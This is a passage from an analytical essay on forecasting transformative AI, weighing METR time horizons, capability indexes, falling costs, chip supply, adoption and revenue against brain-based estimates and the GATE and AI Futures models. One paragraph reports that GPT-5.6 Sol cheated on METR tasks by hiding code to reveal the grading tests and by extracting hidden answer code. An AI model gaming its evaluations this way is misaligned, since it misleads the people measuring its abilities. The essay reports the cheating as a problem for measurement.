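That range is wide for a near-term forecast but narrow compared with the ranges from brain estimates. If every horizon were ten times too high, the date for reaching a one-month horizon would be 14 months later at the faster growth rate and 21 months later at the slower one. A tenfold error in a brain estimate moves hardware parity by about six years, because performance per dollar has been growing much more slowly than horizons, which have grown 3.6-fold to 7-fold a year.

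### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a system's time horizon precisely only if the system fails enough of the longer tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR had little data for setting an upper limit on its horizon. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least reliable, because people had completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the lengths of the others.

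| System | Measured in 2026 | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | About 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May | At least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | June | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
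| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June | Over 270 | Not given |

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR now labels any reading above 16 hours unreliable. The Mythos result can't show which doubling time is right, because the slower rate, counted from Opus 4.6, implied about 16 hours by early May and the faster one about 18.

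METR's (2026) time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depends heavily on how cheating is counted. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours but leaves no data on several informative long tasks.

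None of the three rules is obviously right, because a model that steals an answer hasn't shown whether it can do the task. The lowest and highest figures differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of growth at the faster rate, and the model had already passed the one-month mark under the most generous rule. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible guess, but it relies partly on the trend that the measurement should have tested.

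METR released a new version of its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

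### Half the time, on tidy tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, and that a graph drawn at that level does not show whether models are reliable. Kwa and colleagues had also calculated horizons at 80% success, which were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Requiring 80% success therefore delays every date by about the same amount. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the delay is 10 months when horizons double every 131 days, or 15 months when they double every 196 days.

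The delay could be much longer at still higher standards of reliability. With the same curve as before (β = 0.86), a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of 2.4 hours at 80%, 24 minutes at 95% and under four minutes at 99%. The 95% and 99% figures come only from the formula. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

How much unreliability matters depends on whether somebody can easily check the work. If so, a system that fails half the time can try again. But METR found that on tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would not have raised its success rate above about two thirds. If nobody can check the intermediate steps, errors accumulate. A project of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds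 only 11% of the time if one mistake ruins it.

Most jobs also differ from METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the human testers so few and unrepresentative, that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He points out that the tasks never involve interacting with other people and seldom penalize mistakes.

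Kwa and colleagues checked for this problem by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task involves a limited resource or a changing environment. AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is good evidence against the claim that progress is confined to tidy tasks, though even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

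A larger correction accounts for people's familiarity with their own work. On real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR's timings resemble the contractors', so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. He calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If the employees are 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's testers would be at the same work, that explains most of the difference, leaving a factor of about two to eight for messier tasks and other causes.

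Naam also found that from June to October 2026 the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. This is a more serious challenge than a constant gap, which only delays the forecast by a fixed time, because a growing gap means that the doubling time is wrong. But four months is a short period, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate.

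*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

### Indexes and dollars

Epoch AI also publishes a broader measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines many benchmarks by using models' scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Nguyen and Fithian explain that because the index isn't tied to human time, it can cover far more than METR's tasks, but its points have no everyday meaning.

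Some advances look less dramatic on the ECI. Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm when it reached the top of METR's scale in May 2026, but Marcus pointed out that it was close to the existing trend on the ECI. Later results also show that a single overall score can obscure differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

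Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Astra's four-point lead over Sol would then mean a horizon about 1.7 times as long. Using Anthropic's version of the index, Todd estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If this estimate assumes a 50% success rate, it fits the slower trend, which rises from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 33 hours by late November. The faster trend reaches about 54 hours by then.

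But the index does not consistently support slower forecasts. Epoch AI examined four measures of ability, including the ECI, and found a clear acceleration in several of them around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. It cautioned that progress might not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If each doubling of the time horizon always corresponded to the same gain in points, that would nearly halve the doubling time for Anthropic's models, though Naam attributes much of the change to Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

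Neither measure includes cost, which matters greatly to employers. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 of work on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The highest figure would pay for only 22 hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumed.

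### What horizon would be transformative?

To predict a date for transformative AI from a trend, a forecaster must decide how long a task horizon transformative AI requires. A month is a convenient choice, but there is no evidence that it marks any particular threshold.

Companies already divide year-long projects into pieces that take a person a few weeks, so AI with a one-month horizon might be able to do all the pieces. The threshold could therefore be low if people still divide up the work, notice when the plan is wrong and decide whether the pieces are any good. If AI has to do that as well, its poor results on METR's judgment tasks suggest a much higher threshold, or one that isn't measured in hours.

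The next table extrapolates from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, using the two doubling times. A working year is 2,000 hours and a career is 40 years. Horizons at 80% success are assumed to be a fifth as long as those at 50%.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Reached if doubling takes 131 days | Reached if doubling takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% success | 3.8 | 2027 | 2028 |
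| One month at 80% success | 6.1 | 2028 | 2029 |
| One year at 50% success | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 |
| One year at 80% success | 9.7 | 2029 | 2031 |
| A career at 50% success | 12.7 | 2030 | 2032 |

The thresholds at 50% success differ by a factor of 480, almost as much as Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power, and choosing among them is just as much a matter of judgment. The choice of threshold shifts the predicted date by about three to five years, while a thousandfold difference in the brain estimate shifts it by 17 years at the current rate of improvement in chips. The threshold's effect stays this small only as long as horizons keep doubling this fast, and nobody has yet measured a horizon anywhere near a year.

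The table also applies only to software and similar work. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some essential kind of work is a thousand times shorter than for software and grows at the same rate, it will reach any given threshold about 3.6 years later at the faster rate and 5.4 years later at the slower. This delay matters for forecasts about the whole economy, but a forecaster worried about automated AI research can reasonably ignore most of it.

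Like the brain estimate, the threshold can't be tested in advance. If AI reaches a one-month horizon and the economy barely changes, the threshold may have been too low, or companies may not have adopted the systems yet.

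## From capability to effects on the economy and society

An employer will hand work to AI only if the AI can do it, gets it right often enough, costs less than a person and is available in large enough quantities. The employer then has to reorganize around the AI. Forecasts based on task performance and forecasts based on hardware each cover some of these steps and count the time for the rest as part of the lag between capability and its effects.

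| Step | What capability measures add | What hardware measures add |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | Benchmarks and time horizons | Nothing directly |
| It is reliable enough | Trials on real work | Nothing |
| It costs less than a person | How much computing the AI uses on a task | The price of computing |
| There is enough of it | How much computing each AI worker uses | The number and speed of chips |
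| Organizations adopt it | Little | Little |

If the first four steps proceed side by side, the date of the effect is roughly

$$D = \max(t_{\text{ability}},\, t_{\text{reliability}},\, t_{\text{cost}},\, t_{\text{supply}}) + \text{adoption time}.$$

Suppose AI can first do a certain job in 2027, it becomes cheap enough in 2028, there are enough chips to run it in 2029, and it becomes reliable enough in 2031. If adoption then takes six years, the effect comes in 2037. Getting the chips two years earlier wouldn't change that date, because reliability is the last obstacle. A hardware forecast is valuable for jobs where cost or chip supply is the last obstacle, but it has almost no value for other jobs.

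### From test scores to finished work

Two measures of AI on paid work, published within weeks of each other in the fall of 2025, gave very different results. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared an AI system's work with an expert's, without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The projects had taken people 29 hours on average, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

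The AI systems came from the same generation, so most of the gap must come from the kind of work. GDPval's tasks take about seven hours and come with clear instructions and the necessary files. The freelance projects are longer and often need several kinds of file to work together, and one broken file can make the whole delivery useless. A forecaster who knew only the first result might have expected office work to be automated within a year or two.

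Both figures are now old. OpenAI had reported 71% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 by December 2025. But models still do worse at a real job than on well-defined tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the six models that fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee included the two at the top of its capabilities index.

A model that does well alone may still not help the people who use it. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward believed the reduction had been 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

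METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR considers both unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and some who joined held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Others now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much they get done. METR judges in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up and that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

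The remaining evidence comes from surveys, which are easier to run but less reliable. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median answers were that AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. These estimates should be discounted heavily, because developers in METR's 2025 study misjudged AI's effect on their time by 39 percentage points.

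The difference between speed and value is plausible, though. If AI triples a worker's speed on half of a job and leaves the other half alone, output per hour rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/3} = 1.5.$$

If AI helps only with tasks that take up half of a worker's time, the worker's output cannot more than double, however good AI becomes at those tasks. AI can therefore reach a capability milestone and keep improving while its effect on the whole job levels off.

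### What the work costs

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured how quickly the cost of a given AI capability falls. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching that score fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

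How fast costs fall depends on the skill and on how new it is. Costs fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year in mathematics but only 7 to 10 in games. The cost of matching a given score was falling at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reached that score, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) ranged from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

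This is usually filed under hardware, but cheaper chips explain little of it. The performance that a dollar buys in chips has grown 1.49-fold a year, and

$$\frac{\ln 1.49}{\ln 13} \approx 16\%.$$

Smaller models, better methods, more efficient use of chips and thinner profit margins must account for most of the rest of the price decline. A forecast that fixes the computing needed for a human-level worker at a brain estimate, and then considers only falling chip prices, omits these factors. With cheaper chips alone, a machine at Muehlhauser's limit of 10,000 times a worker's cost would take 23 years to become as cheap as the worker. If prices fall 13-fold a year, it would take 3.6 years, or a little over four if the decline slows with age as Roodman and Bye measured.

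I would not want to rest a date on that calculation: 

benchmark scores are not the same as useful work. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the report's own caveats, among them that developers may train models for the tests and that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model. The cost of human checking doesn't fall 13-fold either. If AI does a task for $10 and a person then spends $20 worth of time checking it, a 13-fold fall in the AI's price saves less than a third of the total.

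Redwood Research tested whether AI's time horizons have grown because developers allow more spending on each task. It limited what the AI could cost relative to a person, and the horizon still doubled about every three months, even under the strictest limit. However, AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the costs look lower than they are for typical work.

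### How many AI workers the chips could run

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. In the year to mid-2026, the total computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

The two figures differ because an agent spends much of its time rereading what it has already seen. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the text that agents process on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models, is stored text of this kind. The size and speed of a chip's memory therefore matter as much as its arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the technology site iXBT, reports that Epoch AI assumes an agent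 has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) already in memory and adds about 1,000 per request. Under those assumptions, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips matches eight H200s, the model it sold two years earlier.

A forecaster can turn a stock of chips into a number of workers with

$$W = N \times a \times u \times \frac{168}{40} \times q.$$

*N* is the number of chips, *a* is the number of agents each chip can run at once, and *u* is the share of chips that run agents for customers. The fraction is there because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. *q* is how much useful work an agent does in an hour compared with a person.

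In January 2026 the world had over 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Wccftech reports a benchmark in which an H200 runs 1.4 coding agents at once. An H200 has more memory than an H100, so using that figure is generous. Suppose a fifth of the chips serve customers and an agent's hour is worth a person's. Then

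$$15{,}000{,}000 \times 1.4 \times 0.2 \times 4.2 \times 1 \approx 18 \text{ million full-time workers}.$$

For comparison, the United States alone has about 100 million knowledge workers, and these chips serve the whole world. So even if AI matched people hour for hour, the hardware of early 2026 could have done only a small part of the world's office work.

The weakest input is *q*, and hardware data can't improve the estimate of it. An agent that works five times as fast as a person but produces something usable only one time in ten has a *q* of 0.5. The number of agents per chip is also uncertain. In the benchmark that Wccftech reports, a GB300 runs 57.5 agents, 41 times as many as an H200, whereas Epoch AI's index gives a ratio of 8. When Epoch AI checked its index against a real model, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput.

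Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, did a similar calculation for chips produced from 2025 through 2027, using forecasts of the supply of high-speed memory. Running the best current models nonstop, those chips could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could work as many hours as 8 billion. The choice of model changes the estimate by a factor of 11 to 57, far more than a year of chip production does.

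On these numbers, a chip shortage is unlikely to hold back office automation for long. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. Supply growth may also slow, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to run only about 2.2 times as many agents per chip as the GB300.

Adding more agents also doesn't make up for missing ability. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam argues from experiments that larger groups of agents solve many problems sooner, but that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, so large groups can contribute to hard problems, but nobody has published how much a hundred agents would have achieved.

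### Effects so far

The clearest economic effect of AI to date comes from building the hardware. According to Epoch AI, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that data center construction had raised US GDP by much less, about 0.3% so far, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Most of the money is spent on imported equipment, which adds to investment but not to domestic production.

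Neither number measures AI's usefulness, because a country that built data centers and left them empty would get the same boost from construction. The evidence for usefulness would be higher output per hour, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large."

AI may be reducing employment among young workers in some occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, but they did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into them.

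The two findings are consistent if companies are leaving junior positions unfilled instead of dismissing people. AI could also explain little of either finding, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, just before ChatGPT appeared. Older workers' steadier employment is some evidence against that explanation, but many hiring slumps hurt beginners most. In October 2026, Todd still saw no large effect on overall employment.

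### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. Products spread only as fast as people, companies and institutions change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work.

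"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. American hospitals adopted the tool, but it turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. Counting users also exaggerates how far a technology has spread. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

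If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the adoption time in the formula for *D* is decades long. A ten-year error in the date of hardware parity or a capability milestone would then matter less than an error about how fast institutions change, which neither kind of forecast covers.

Some adoption since then has been much faster. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians can start using a tool without asking anyone and can check its output. Large organizations are moving more slowly. In a McKinsey survey cited by Tom's Hardware, 40% of respondents from large organizations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This difference is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, though the speed of the change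 in mathematics would have surprised most people.

A stronger reply is that AI could have enormous effects without being widely adopted. A handful of companies do most frontier AI research. They own the chips, understand the tools and need no regulator's approval to let AI write their code. If AI automated that research, much better systems could follow while hospitals were still running pilot projects. These companies are adopting AI quickly. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't continue for long. The figure also measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much research they complete.

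The reply works better for some outcomes than for others. Someone worried about losing control of AI can largely ignore the adoption step, because one company's internal systems might be enough to cause the problem, but someone forecasting wages has to account for it. A far more capable AI might be easier to adopt, since it could fit into an existing office much as a new employee does, but it would still face licensing rules, liability and customers who want to deal with a person.

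### Revenue as a third indicator

AI companies' revenue depends on all five steps. Customers keep paying only if the AI does something they want at an acceptable quality and price, and the company has enough chips to serve them. Revenue is also measured in dollars, so measuring it doesn't require judging what a brain does or how long a task takes.

Its recent growth has been extraordinary. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. Li and Bye put recent growth at fivefold a year for the leading developers. Seventeen months of growth at that rate, from July 2026 to the end of 2027, gives

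$$\$100 \text{ billion} \times 5^{17/12} \approx \$980 \text{ billion},$$

which agrees with their own extrapolation of roughly $1 trillion. That would be a little under 1% of world output. Two more years at the same rate would bring it to $25 trillion, about a fifth of what the world produces today. So by about 2030 either the trend will have broken or AI will have become one of the largest parts of the economy.

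The trend may already be breaking. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Fivefold annual growth would have added 31% in that time. Two months at one company is weak evidence, and OpenAI disputes this description. A widely reported figure of $70 billion in September turned out to count sales through partners in full. That accounting difference equals only two and a half months of fivefold annual growth, so it hardly affects a long extrapolation, but it can easily hide a short slowdown or create the appearance of one.

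Falling prices make revenue harder to interpret. If revenue grows fivefold while the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold, customers could be getting up to 65 times as much work of that quality. The true figure is lower, because many customers buy newer and more expensive models. If competition pushed prices down fast enough, AI could even take over a great deal of work while revenue stayed flat.

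Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the computing from the coming chips served paying customers at today's prices, it would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. On the fivefold trend, revenue would reach that level 7 to 12 months after the end of 2027, so companies seem to be building somewhat ahead of demand. But if prices for the same work fell 13-fold a year until the end of 2027, the same computing would earn only about $100 to $210 billion. Revenue depends on whether developers have better models to sell by then, so hardware data alone isn't enough to predict it.

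Revenue also gives less warning than a benchmark or a chip order, because it rises while the effect is happening. And it would not reflect the one route to large effects that bypasses adoption, which is AI companies automating their own research. When OpenAI's researchers use the company's own agents, this use brings in no revenue and takes up chips that could serve customers. A company close to automating its research might well shift more chips to that work, and its revenue would then grow more slowly.

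## Models that combine both methods, and the record so far

A trend in what AI can do lasts only as long as whatever drives it, and computing drives much of it. Forecasters can therefore predict the supply of computing first, then estimate what AI trained with it will be able to do. Two models from 2025, Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Model, take this approach. In both, investment pays for chips, research improves chips and algorithms, and the resulting effective compute determines how much work AI can take over. They differ mainly in how they estimate the effective compute needed to automate that work. GATE starts from the human brain, while the AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons.

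### GATE

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates an economy that invests in AI. Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, and the economy reinvests part of that output in AI.

One input is the current price of computing. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year, so a dollar buys hardware that performs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a year. That price holds only for small orders. In the model, the cost of adding chips rises steeply when the world adds them faster, because a new chip factory takes about two years to start producing. About 30% of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

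Research spending improves both chips and software. For software, the basic equation is

$$g_S = \theta \, S^{-\phi} \, I^{\lambda},$$

where *S* is the efficiency of software, *g<sub>S</sub>* is its growth rate and *I* is spending on research. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. λ sets how much extra spending helps, and θ sets the overall pace. A better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful, whereas a better chip design helps only those who buy new chips.

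The model then divides the effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Running a system for longer can make up for less training, within limits. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a system trained with 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and given 100 times the usual compute on each task performs like one trained with 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

The next step converts effective compute into automated work. GATE arranges all the tasks in the economy by how much effective compute AI needs to do them. Three numbers describe the arrangement: the share of tasks that AI can already do (*f*<sub>0</sub>), the effective compute needed for the hardest task (*T*), and the number of orders of magnitude between the next task to fall and the last one (Δ). Between those two points, the automated share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute *C*:

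$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} T - \Delta)}{\Delta}.$$

As an invented example, suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks, the hardest task needs 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP and Δ is 6. AI starts taking over further tasks at 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and can do 55% of all tasks at 10<sup>33</sup>. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured for 2020 to 2025, the share rises by about 15 percentage points a year. With a Δ of 3, it rises by 31 points a year but starts three years later. Changing Δ therefore changes how much warning the economy gets before full automation, but not the date of full automation, which depends on *T*.

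According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the rival model, GATE estimates the training requirement, *T*, by the same method as Cotra's report. That method starts with Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and adjusts it upward. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034.

In GATE, an imaginary planner invests to maximize everyone's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop. Real investors do not, so Epoch AI offers an optional extension in which investors are uncertain about this and learn from results. GATE is therefore better suited to showing how fast an economy could reach a given *T* than to predicting what companies will spend.

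GATE also has no separate place for data shortages or for the difference between mental and physical work, simplifications that Epoch AI acknowledges.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027. The group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Two of its forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, chose their own settings for the model and published separate forecasts.

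The model first predicts when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace the whole programming staff of a company developing AGI. The forecaster guesses what time horizon such an AI would need, then extrapolates from the time horizons and effective compute of past systems to estimate how much effective compute would produce that horizon. The rest of the calculation estimates when a leading developer will have that much.

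METR's extrapolation assumes that horizons keep doubling at a steady rate. The AI Futures Model allows for slower growth in chips, money and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI that speeds up AI research, which would bring it closer. It also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. The reasoning is that if AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which can't happen if it doubles at a steady rate.

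This last assumption is very powerful. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

$$\frac{131}{1 - 0.9} = 1{,}310 \text{ days},$$

or about three and a half years. With a steady doubling time, the horizon would have grown only about a thousandfold by then. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a steady one and changed nothing else, his model's date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. A steady trend with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, gave 2030.

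Besides programming, AI research requires choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, a skill the group calls *research taste*. The model's second stage estimates how long AI will take to go from automated coder to *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. The third stage covers AI improving itself. Its milestones include AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, and superintelligence, which is much better than any human at virtually all of it. The group runs the model many times with different settings and reports the spread of dates.

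The group describes the model's conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough, and many of the settings are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo was also nervous about relying so much on METR's trend. He didn't know whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month at 80% success or one of a hundred years.

### Why the group stopped using the brain

The group preferred time horizons because it thought that, by 2025, benchmark performance was better evidence than the brain of how much computing might be enough. In 1988 or 2000, the brain was the only available guide, because nobody could have plotted a useful trend in what AI was able to do. The group conceded that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real work. As a rule of thumb, it expected a trend to last about as long again as it already had, which rules out confidently extending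 METR's trend for thirty years.

Switching from brain-based requirements to task milestones changed the dates less than the argument might suggest. The group reports that Davidson's model, which uses Cotra's brain-based requirement, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with current growth rates. GATE's date of 2034 is only a few years later than the AI Futures Model's dates for the automated coder. These dates agree less closely than they seem to, since full automation of programming should come before AGI. But all these models rely on rapid growth in effective compute, so even very different requirements are met within a few years of each other.

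The group also thinks that forecasts based on the brain have a "surprisingly good track record", singling out those of Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. By its account, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, and Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010. The 2010 date repeats Yudkowsky's misreading of *Mind Children*, in which Moravec expected human equivalence around 2028, so his forecast has held up better than the group suggests.

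However, the group praises these forecasters by comparing them with what their contemporaries "probably would have said", and it gives no figures for that. The forecasts also look good mainly because many people now expect AGI in the next few years. AGI has not arrived, so the verdict rests partly on comparing old predictions with new ones.

### Several years later, then several years earlier

The model behind *AI 2027* predicted that the "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding version of the automated coder, would arrive in January 2027 if the growth of horizons accelerated and in September 2028 if it did not. With Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 model gave a date of December 2031, three to five years later.

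Many readers took this to mean that AI was progressing more slowly. Kokotajlo encouraged that reading when he wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario (quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*). 一色, writing in the Japanese trade press, attributed the later dates to physical obstacles such as power shortages and limited chip supply (*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*).

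Those explanations cover only part of the change. The group says that corrections to the model mattered more than new evidence about AI. It divides the five-year version of the delay as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help with research before it can automate coding | 2 years |
| Computing and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing for experiments as well as labor | 1 year |
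| New estimates for other settings, mainly the growth of time horizons | 1 year |

Two mistakes had exaggerated how much AI would help with research. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. A programming error had also made the help from AI grow too quickly.

Kokotajlo intuitively expected events to follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two, but he mostly deferred to the model and forecast the automated coder for about 2030. Lifland was glad he had set his earlier forecast later than the old model's, and he did the same with the new model, forecasting mid-2032 instead of its late 2030.

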